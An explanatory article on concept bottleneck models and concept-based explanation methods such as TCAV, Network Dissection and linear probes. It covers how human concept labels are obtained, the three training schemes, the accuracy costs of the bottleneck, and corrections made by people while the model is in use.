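# Concept bottleneck models and the human labels they depend on

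## Concepts, labels and explanations

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of properties people have names for, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. This design is meant to make the answer explainable. A person can read the intermediate predictions, compare them with the picture, and change one to see whether the answer changes. But the model can learn to recognize a bone spur only from examples that someone has labeled as having one or not. Such labels take expert time, often contain mistakes, and do not exist for most tasks.

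*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to grade osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease, in knee x-rays. If the model grades a knee as severe, she may want to know whether it would still do so if it had found no bone spur. She can't test this with an ordinary neural network, because it goes straight from pixels to grade and she can't point to any part of it that represents bone spurs. A concept bottleneck model has a number for the bone spur, so she can set it to "absent", have the model recompute the grade, and see whether it is still severe.

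Her answer is about the model rather than the knee. Koh and colleagues use swelling as an example. Swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, in which case reducing the swelling would not treat the disease. A model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value could still improve that prediction. This kind of explanation describes how the model computes its grade, and the radiologist still has to judge whether that computation is good medicine.

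### What a training example contains

A concept is a property of the input that people can name and recognise. Each training example for a concept bottleneck model has three parts: the input x, the concept labels c, and the task label y. In the knee data, x is an x-ray, c contains ten graded values for bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at different places in the joint, and y is a four-step severity grade. In the other dataset that Koh and colleagues use, x is a photograph of a bird, c contains 112 yes-or-no labels for properties such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of 200 species.

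The fixed list of properties is the model's concept vocabulary. If it has k entries, one part of the model, g, turns the input into k predicted concept values, and another part, the head f, turns those k values into the answer:

predicted concepts = g(x), predicted answer = f(g(x)).

Task accuracy is how well f(g(x)) matches y, and concept accuracy is how well g(x) matches c, averaged over the concepts. A model may get every colour right and still name the wrong species because the concept list lacks the one mark that separates two similar birds. It may also name the right species despite getting a few colours wrong. Concept accuracy is only as reliable as the labels and examples used to measure it. Koh and colleagues warn that on a skewed set of test examples, a model can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept.

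Concepts differ from raw features, such as brightness or the direction of an edge, which a handwritten formula can compute directly from pixels without human labels. No such formula exists for "bone spur", so the model has to learn from labelled cases how pixels relate to that concept.

A task label differs from a concept label only in its role. Radiologists assign both the bone-spur values and the severity grade, and they use the spur values when deciding the grade. Bird species is the task label in the bird data, but it could be a concept in a model that predicts the habitat in a photograph.

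### Networks, scores and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, the pixels) and computes a new list, its activations, which it passes to the next layer. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a face-recognition network whose early layers detect simple edges and texture. Its later layers relate distant parts of the face, such as the eyes and the mouth, and the last layer gives a probability for each person in the training data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in all the layers until the final output fits the task labels, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should represent.

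The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space may correspond to more stripes, or to a mixture of fur, grass and camera angle that no language has a word for. To link a direction to a concept, someone has to compare it with examples. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the usual procedure, which is to run examples with and without stripes through the network, collect the activations, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The designers of a concept bottleneck model instead choose the concepts first, reserve one neuron for each, and train that neuron on concept labels.

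A linear classifier multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. It is about the most readable classifier there is, since each weight shows how much one input counts and in which direction. The raw sum can be any number, positive or negative. When the next step is to turn such a score into a probability, the score goes by the name of logit, and the function that converts it is the sigmoid:

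σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)).

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. A bird model that computes a logit of 2 for "black wing" therefore gives a probability of about 88% that the wing is black. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 88% of the wings given this probability are black.

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. CLIP, the best-known one in this field, represents images and texts as points in the same space, as Lee and colleagues explain. The closeness of a photograph to the phrase "a bird with a black wing" measures how well the phrase fits, so CLIP might replace the human labeller.

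### Two measures for rare concepts

Plain accuracy overstates how well a model detects rare concepts. In the bird data, the average concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a program that has learned nothing can be right about 90% of the time by always answering "absent".

The F1 score corrects for this by ignoring the easy absences. It combines precision, the share of the model's "present" answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual presences that the model finds:

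F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Take 100 photographs, ten of which show a black wing. A model flags twelve and is right about eight of them. Its precision is 8/12, its recall 8/10, and its F1 about 0.73, although its plain accuracy is 94%. The program that always answers "absent" has an F1 of zero. On the birds, Koh and colleagues report an average concept error of about 3% for their bottleneck models and an average F1 of 0.92. (The knee concepts are grades and not yes-or-no answers, so there they report the typical size of the miss, the root mean square error.)

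F1 depends on the threshold, the probability at which the model starts to answer "present". The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on any single threshold. The curve plots the share of presences that the model catches against the share of absences that it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the ranking matters, a model that outputs 0.51 for every black wing and 0.49 for every other wing scores 1, even though its probabilities are close to useless for judging how sure to be.

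### Which concepts, and who says they are present

Discussions of "where the concepts come from" usually conflate who chooses the list of concepts with who or what determines which of them are present in each example. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, separates the two as "concept semantics" and "concept grounding", and notes that earlier work had left the distinction largely implicit.

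The list of concepts and their values can come from different sources. In the knee example, the list comes from medical convention and the values from radiologists. Many of the recent models in the survey take the list from a large language model and the values from a vision-language model. Others keep a list written by people and use a vision-language model only to detect the concepts. A claim that a method "needs no human concepts" is therefore ambiguous, and a reader should check whether the method automates choosing the concepts, detecting them, or both.

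Gaps in the vocabulary and inconsistent labels also cause different failures. If the vocabulary lacks the mark that separates two species, labelling everything else perfectly will not make up for it. When one worker records a species' belly as red and another records it as reddish-brown, adding more colours to the list probably makes the disagreement worse.

The available labels also affect which concepts make the list. The knee dataset came with 18 clinical concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because each was absent in at least 95% of the training x-rays, leaving too few positive cases to learn from. They cut the bird list from 312 concepts to 112 for a similar reason. Rare features such as bone cysts are still meaningful to radiologists, but the resulting model has no concept for them.

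A person can label whether a concept is present during training or when the model is in use. During training, each label is one of thousands that shape every later prediction. The trained model needs no concept labels to run, but a person can still intervene by overwriting a concept value it has predicted. For example, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that value for that patient. The correction doesn't change the model used for the next patient, and Koh and colleagues left it as an open problem how a model might learn from such corrections. A developer pays for a training label once and can buy it from a stranger months in advance, whereas an intervention requires a competent person to be there when the model is in use.

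### Attributes before deep learning

The two-step idea is older than its present name. In computer vision it flourished around 2009, when researchers called concepts "attributes".

*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system computed low-level features such as pixel values and edge directions, then fed them to 65 classifiers for attributes such as "eyeglasses", "gray hair" and "round jaw". A final classifier compared the two faces' scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only those on which three workers agreed. They collected more than 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. The researchers chose the attributes themselves and included "attractive woman" as well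 as "eyeglasses", so "a property people can name" can be interpreted loosely.

The same work already contained an alternative to labelling attributes. "Simile" classifiers learned to recognise whether, for example, a mouth resembled that of a particular reference person, and they needed only photographs labelled with that person's name. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of face pairs, the attributes reached 83.62% accuracy, the similes 84.14%, and the two together 85.29%. The difference between the first two figures is well within the margin of error, so the hand-labelled attributes were not measurably more accurate than the similes, but they did provide a description in ordinary words.

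*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) uses attributes because they carry over to new classes. A system that has learned "stripes" and "paws" from other animals can recognise a zebra without training on pictures of zebras, provided someone tells it that zebras have stripes and no paws. It predicts the attributes of a new image, then looks for the class whose description fits best. The dataset has over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. According to ISTA's download page for the dataset, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the attribute values come from an existing table with one row for each kind of animal, which psychologists had published in 1991, so nobody labelled the individual images. Every zebra photograph therefore has the same values, even if grass hides half the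 zebra. Getting concept labels this way took little work because the attributes and their values existed before the images were collected.

In *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues list several problems with classifying images by first detecting their attributes. The attribute detectors are trained without regard to the final task, so they may predict attributes very well and still not give the best classification. The standard method treats attributes as independent, which they generally are not. Attributes are also expensive to obtain, and the people who label them are not always reliable.

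End-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from pixels to answer, avoided all three problems by not using attributes. The network of Taigman and colleagues was trained on four million photographs labelled only with the person's identity. It reached 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with the 85.29% reached five years earlier, and came close to the 97.53% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for people who saw only the cropped face. The later system also had far more data and more than 120 million adjustable parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping attributes. Still, Koh and colleagues recount that many concluded a model could be accurate or could base its answers on human concepts, but not both.

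Their own contribution was to put the concept layer inside a deep network, where it reduced accuracy much less than people had expected. Interest returned slowly at first, then quickly. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

### A wider family under the same initials

The abbreviation "CBM" has two meanings in the literature. In most work, including the survey by Knab and colleagues, it means a concept bottleneck model. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) use it for any concept-based model, meaning one that has a learned vocabulary of concepts and a classifier that depends only on those concepts. This larger group includes concept bottleneck models, which they abbreviate as "CBNM". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) also uses "CBM" in the wider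 sense.

The difference matters because many concept-based models learn without any concept labels. Some push their concepts to be sparse, so that different ones respond to different examples, and some tie each concept to a part of a training image. What the members of the family share is the form of the explanation. In the usual case the score of a class y is a weighted sum,

score of y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k,

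where z₁ to z_k are the concept values for the input and each weight states how much that concept counts towards the class. The explanation of a decision is the list of values with their weights: black wing 0.9, weight 2; red belly 0.1, weight −1; and so on. This list is faithful in a strict sense, because the score depends on the input only through it. It is informative only if the number under "black wing" really tracks black wings, and the arithmetic cannot guarantee that.

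## Explaining a finished network with labelled examples of a concept

A concept bottleneck model needs its concepts before training starts, but often a network already exists, works well and would be expensive to replace. Post-hoc methods leave such a network unchanged and use labelled examples of a concept to look for it in the network's activations. They still need human labels, but to explain the network rather than train it.

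### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known of these methods is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the network's activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

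Next she takes photographs of zebras. For each one, she works out how the network's logit for "zebra", h, would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v.

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast the logit rises with each activation for photograph x, and the dot means multiplying the gradient and v entry by entry and adding the products. In a layer of two neurons with a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. A score near 1 means stripes count towards "zebra" in almost all of these photographs, and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent effect.

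Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

The method can work with few labelled examples. For the class "dumbbell", 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" influenced the network's prediction more than the other concepts tried. The analyst can choose the concept long after training, and it need not be one of the network's classes.

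To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The reliability of the captions differed for each network. They measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. They also showed 50 crowdworkers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

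In a medical test of TCAV, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. TCAV gave a fairly high score for "mild" to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised on the study said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at the mild grade. TCAV had found a plausible cause of the error, but it gave her no way to make that change.

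### Matching single neurons to labelled pixels

With TCAV, the analyst picks a concept and looks for its direction. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead start from a single neuron and look for the concept that fits it best, which takes far more labels. Their dataset, Broden, merges several existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

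The neurons in question respond separately to each region of an image, so each one produces a coarse map of where it is active. Network Dissection keeps only the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole dataset. It then compares those places with the pixels labelled as, say, "lamp":

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region.

The neuron counts as a lamp detector if its intersection over union (IoU) for "lamp" exceeds 0.04 and no other concept scores higher. This is a low threshold. If the neuron marks 100 pixels, the lamp covers 110, and only ten are in both regions, the IoU is 10/200, or 0.05, which is above the threshold.

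Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the automatic names described what the neurons responded to, counting only neurons that people had already been able to name. In the last of the five layers tested, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the names written by people but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the Broden dataset had too few words for simple colours and textures. A neuron that responds consistently to something missing from the dataset still gets a poor score.

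It isn't obvious that single neurons should match concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of one layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the network's answers stay the same. However, the rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Single neurons are therefore more likely to match concepts than random directions are, but a network can be just as accurate with far fewer neurons that match concepts.

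### How much a probe can recover

The linear classifier in TCAV is also used on its own, as a linear probe. Koh and colleagues trained probes on a standard network to test how well the probes could recover the concepts that a bottleneck model learns directly.

| | Probe on a standard network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: average concept error | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: average F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
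| Knees: concept RMSE | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knees: average correlation with labels | 0.72 | 0.84 |

An error of 0.09 on the birds is hardly better than always answering "absent", but the F1 of 0.77 shows that the probes detected many of the concepts that were present. For the knees, Koh and colleagues had rescaled the grades to a standard deviation of 1, so the probe's typical error was about two thirds of a standard deviation. Probes did no better on a self-explaining neural network, which is meant to learn interpretable features without concept labels, and the error on the knees was also 0.68.

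The probes and the bottleneck models learned from the same kind of labels. A probe can only reweight activations the network learned for another purpose, while the labels in a bottleneck model shape the activations themselves. If concept labels already exist for the whole training set, using them in training predicts the concepts more accurately than training a probe afterwards. TCAV is better suited to people who have a finished network and a few dozen examples.

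### Readable does not mean used

Even a perfect probe would not show whether a network uses the information the probe finds, because activations can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could read out a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. A property placed at random doesn't help with the task, so finding it in the activations doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise treats probe results as correlational evidence.

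Koh and colleagues add that a probe gives no way to test this by intervention. A probe gives the radiologist a direction associated with a narrow joint space, but it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept, whereas in a bottleneck model she overwrites one number.

TCAV's sensitivity test is a reply to this objection. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain that the accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes the concept, while the directional derivative indicates whether its prediction uses it. If the later layers ignored the direction v, S would be zero for every photograph. A nonzero S therefore shows that they respond to v, but it is weaker evidence that they use the concept, because the labelled examples determine what v stands for. If the striped photographs also contain more grass than the random ones, v partly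 represents grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from such accompaniments. They trained an ordinary probe for "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way, with no examples of the concept, still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each concept also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The result probably overstates the problem, because using the first probe to select the false alarms gave the second some information about horses. Even so, it shows that high accuracy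 doesn't prove a probe has found the intended concept.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested explanation methods on a concept whose true importance was zero. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained one artefact, the view through a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. Then they pasted the artefact into the images they used to examine the classifier, mostly those of melanomas. A linear probe still assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, and the figure rose with the correlation between artefact and melanoma in those images. Two scores based on concept activation vectors also flagged it.

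Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, and attributes to each concept only the variation in activations that no stronger variable explains. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact. Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON identified only the person's sex as an influence, whereas the probe also identified several health variables. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result. The method needs only a few hundred labelled examples, but it can correct only for concepts that someone has labelled. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, but it doesn't show which one.

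### The same network, different labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence that explanations depend on the labelled examples, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, twice with each method, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden.

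Network Dissection gave about half of 123 neurons (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix) very different names depending on whether it used labels from ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was a pool-table detector according to ADE20k and a horse detector according to Pascal. Only seven of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that respond to two things would explain few of the differences. TCAV produced directions for 32 concepts from each dataset. The directions separated a concept's presence from its absence well, with an average area under the ROC curve above 85%, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A third, simpler method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with one dataset, and by plaything and road with the other.

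Pascal and ADE20k differ in their photographs as well as their labels. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. Few such datasets exist, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that defining a dataset for even one concept can take substantial human effort. It also notes that probing finds only concepts that someone thought to look for.

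Results can shift even within one dataset, because TCAV draws new random photographs for each run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the direction v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. It is easy to add more of these because they need no labels. Even so, the TCAV score may still vary between runs, for example from 0.7 to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues trace this to the score's yes-or-no count. When a concept has almost no influence, S is close to zero, and a tiny change in v can flip its sign. They replace the count with a smooth function, under which an S near zero counts as about one half.

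*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses a similar problem for single neurons. The procedure draws many random samples from the labelled dataset, uses each to name the neuron, and reports how often each name comes up. Both remedies deal with chance variation, but they would not reveal that Pascal's bedroom images are unrepresentative, because every sample would come from Pascal.

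### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the fixtures first and infers the room from them. That would be odd if the fixtures were harder to recognise than the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a standard image network. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, and adjusted it to make rare and common categories comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they help to explain. On the birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten scene classes examined more closely, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. For "bathroom" and "kitchen", all five top concepts were harder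 to learn.

This comparison favours the classes, because whole networks were trained on them, while the concepts were predicted by only a linear classifier, using features from a network that wasn't trained on them. The bottleneck's F1 of 0.92 shows that a network can learn the bird concepts when it is trained on them. But a post-hoc explanation describes a network that never had that training, so the doubt is reasonable in that case.

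Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle, using 125 crowdworkers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present in a photograph, and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. With 8 concepts, they found 71.7% of those present and spent a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and spent a median of 46 seconds. The researchers had picked images for which correct concept answers always led to the network's choice. The participants' answers led to that choice 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Another group, who saw ten example images per class and no concepts, guessed the network's choice correctly 60.0% of the time and took under 12 seconds per image. Individual results varied by more than 20 percentage points in every group,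 so the advantage of concepts over examples is slight at best.

When participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore set an upper limit of 32. This limit is rough, because recognition was already declining between 8 and 16 concepts and the study offered no option between 32 and 64. Developers debugging a model might also accept longer lists. Still, the study tested weighted sums of concepts in general, and the bird bottleneck, which has 112 concepts, also gives explanations in this form.

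## How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model from an ordinary image network. They resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and add a training penalty for any difference between a neuron's value and its concept label. The network up to and including that layer is g, and the rest is the head f, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)).

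The network g is much larger than f. In the knee model, g is an 18-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and f is a three-layer network. In the bird model, g is a larger image network and f is a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the 112 concepts for each species. A person can read each weight in that layer, but g is as opaque as any other network.

### One knee from start to finish

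Take a simplified knee model with three yes-or-no concepts, which predicts whether the arthritis is severe. (The real model has ten graded concepts and predicts the grade as a number.) For one x-ray, g gives a bone spur 0.2, a narrowed joint space 0.9, and sclerosis, the hardening of the bone, 0.5. The head has learned the weights 3, 2 and 1 and a constant of −2:

score = −2 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9.

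The sigmoid turns a score of 0.9 into a probability of 0.71. A reader can also see from the sum that the narrowed joint adds 1.8 to the score and the spur only 0.6.

The radiologist sees a clear spur on the x-ray that g missed, so she sets the spur to 1 and leaves the other two values unchanged. The score becomes −2 + 3 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 3.3, and the probability rises to 0.96. If she had ruled the spur out and set it to 0, the score would have been 0.3 and the probability 0.57, so "severe" would still have been more likely than not according to this model.

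### Three ways to train it

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from labels. L_C is the loss on a concept, and L_Y is the loss on the task. For the knees, both are the squared difference between prediction and label. For the birds, both are the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining these losses. In the formulas, i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

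Independent training fits the two parts separately:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ),
f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

Independent training uses the concept labels twice, as targets for the concept predictor g and as training inputs for the head f. The head receives g's predicted concept values only when the model is in use.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits the head to its predictions:

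f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Concept labels now serve only as the targets for g. The head can adapt to g's mistakes. For example, if g often misses spurs but is reliable on joint space, the head can give more weight to joint space.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

Only the second term uses the concept labels, and λ sets its weight. Task errors can now also change g, including what each concept neuron responds to. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes a standard network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows without limit, training approaches the sequential scheme.

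The simplified knee model shows how much λ matters. Suppose the arthritis is severe and the labels mark the spur and the narrowing as present and the sclerosis as absent. The concept losses are −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for the spur, 0.11 for the narrowing and 0.69 for the sclerosis, or 2.41 in total. The task loss is −ln 0.71 = 0.34. With λ = 1, the joint loss is 2.75, mostly from the concepts. With λ = 0.01, it is about 0.37, of which the concepts account for only 0.02, so predicting the spur correctly barely lowers the loss except through its effect on the severity prediction.

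Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best task accuracy while the model still predicted the concepts well. They chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The value that worked for the birds was far too small for the knees.

Once training is over, all three versions work in the same way, and none of them needs concept labels.

The three training schemes differ in the form of the values the head learns from. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) notes that an independently trained head learns from labels of 0 and 1, whereas the other two schemes train it on graded predictions. (In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, these predictions are raw logits.) *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) calls a finished model "hard" if its head receives only zeros and ones, and "soft"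 if it receives probabilities. A hard model's head receives a 1 whether the predicted probability of a concept such as narrowing is 0.51 or 0.9. A soft model's head can use the difference, which often makes it more accurate, but the exact probabilities may also carry information unrelated to the concept. This problem is called leakage, and joint training is especially prone to it.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

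Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes in 2020 on 36,369 knee observations (each of one patient's knee at one visit) and 11,788 bird photographs. Lower values are better in both columns.

| | Knees: RMSE of the grade | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard network, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 0.162 |

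On the knees, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard network, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. That difference is larger than the variation between training runs, but it would hardly matter to a patient. On the birds, the joint model got about 20 photographs in 100 wrong, compared with 17 or 18 for the standard network. The sequential model got 24 wrong, almost 40% more than the standard network. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models "comparable" to standard ones, which is fair for the joint model but overstates how well the other two did on the birds.

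The controls help show where accuracy is lost. The standard network in the table also has a layer with only k neurons, and a version without this narrow layer had nearly the same error on the birds, 0.173, so reducing the image to 112 numbers does little harm. The concept labels do little harm either, since the network that learned them as a side task had the lowest error of all. However, that network's answer could draw on anything in the image. Accuracy on the birds seems to fall because the answer must depend on the listed concepts alone. The side-task network is more accurate but doesn't allow interventions, because its concept predictions don't feed into its answer and overwriting them has no effect.

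If that is right, bottleneck models should fall further behind standard networks as the concept list shrinks, and they do. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) jointly trained ordinary concept bottleneck models on the birds. These models named the right species 71.0% of the time, against 71.2% for a standard network, but only 56.5% of the time with a random quarter of the 112 concepts. On a set of animal photographs, the bottleneck model was less than two percentage points behind the standard network when it had all 85 concepts, and 13 points behind when it had a tenth of them.

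Park reports more recent bird figures of about 67% for ordinary concept bottleneck models, hard or soft, and 72% for a new model that represents which concepts tend to occur together. The training set-ups differ, so the percentages are comparable only within each study.

### Correcting concepts

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, simulating a person who always knows the right value. For the knees, they first corrected each concept on its own in a separate set of x-rays and ranked the concepts by how much this helped. They then corrected concepts in the test x-rays, using that order for every patient. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much bigger improvement than any choice of training scheme had made.

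The researchers take this as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but add that careful studies with people would be needed to show it. The result also calls for caution because radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in people whose arthritis reached a certain grade at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A "true" value other than zero therefore contains information about the grade that a radiologist looking at a single x-ray may not have.

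Real sources of corrections also make mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several sources on an artificial task about robots. In one setting, a concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. Perfect corrections of all uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 92.0%. Corrections from an expert source raised it to 86.0%, while corrections from a language model lowered it to 83.6%. When the expert source corrected at most one concept instead of all the uncertain ones, accuracy was higher, at 88.6%.

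How much a correction helps also depends on the training scheme. On the knee task, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but best once all ten concepts were set to their true values. An invented example shows why. Suppose g outputs 0.6 whenever there is a spur. A head trained on true values might give the spur a weight of 3. A head trained on g's predictions needs a weight of 5 to get the same effect, because 5 × 0.6 = 3. If a radiologist corrects the prediction to 1, the second head adds 5, which is too much. The first head correctly adds 3, but without the correction it adds only 1.8.

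One remedy is to train the head on both predicted and true concept values. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that uses brain scans to assess how a tumour responds to treatment. During training, the method randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values and penalises the head if its output from this mixture differs from its output from the predictions alone. When the researchers removed one component at a time, performance fell most without this step.

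Corrections can even increase a model's error. This happened, slightly, when Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 and replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. Training had put so little weight on the concept labels that the model's neurons no longer matched the concepts well, so its head had learned to use values that differed from the true ones. When the researchers replaced the three-layer knee head with a single linear layer, accuracy without corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. A model with good task and concept accuracy may therefore still respond poorly to corrections.

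In the bird models, the joint and sequential heads take logits, and a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile of that neuron's values in the training data, and the logit of an absent concept to the 5th percentile. They also corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person would name the wing colour rather than answer yes or no for each colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, which they chose at random. How to choose which concept to correct is a separate research topic. The results are optimistic because the "true" values were those of the species, not the individual bird.

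Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the percentile rule has no basis in probability theory. A neuron's typical output when the concept is present depends on the distribution of its values, which the rule replaces with one conventional number. Koh and colleagues had their own doubts about the rule. They trained a joint bird model whose head took probabilities, so that a person could enter 0 or 1. Corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

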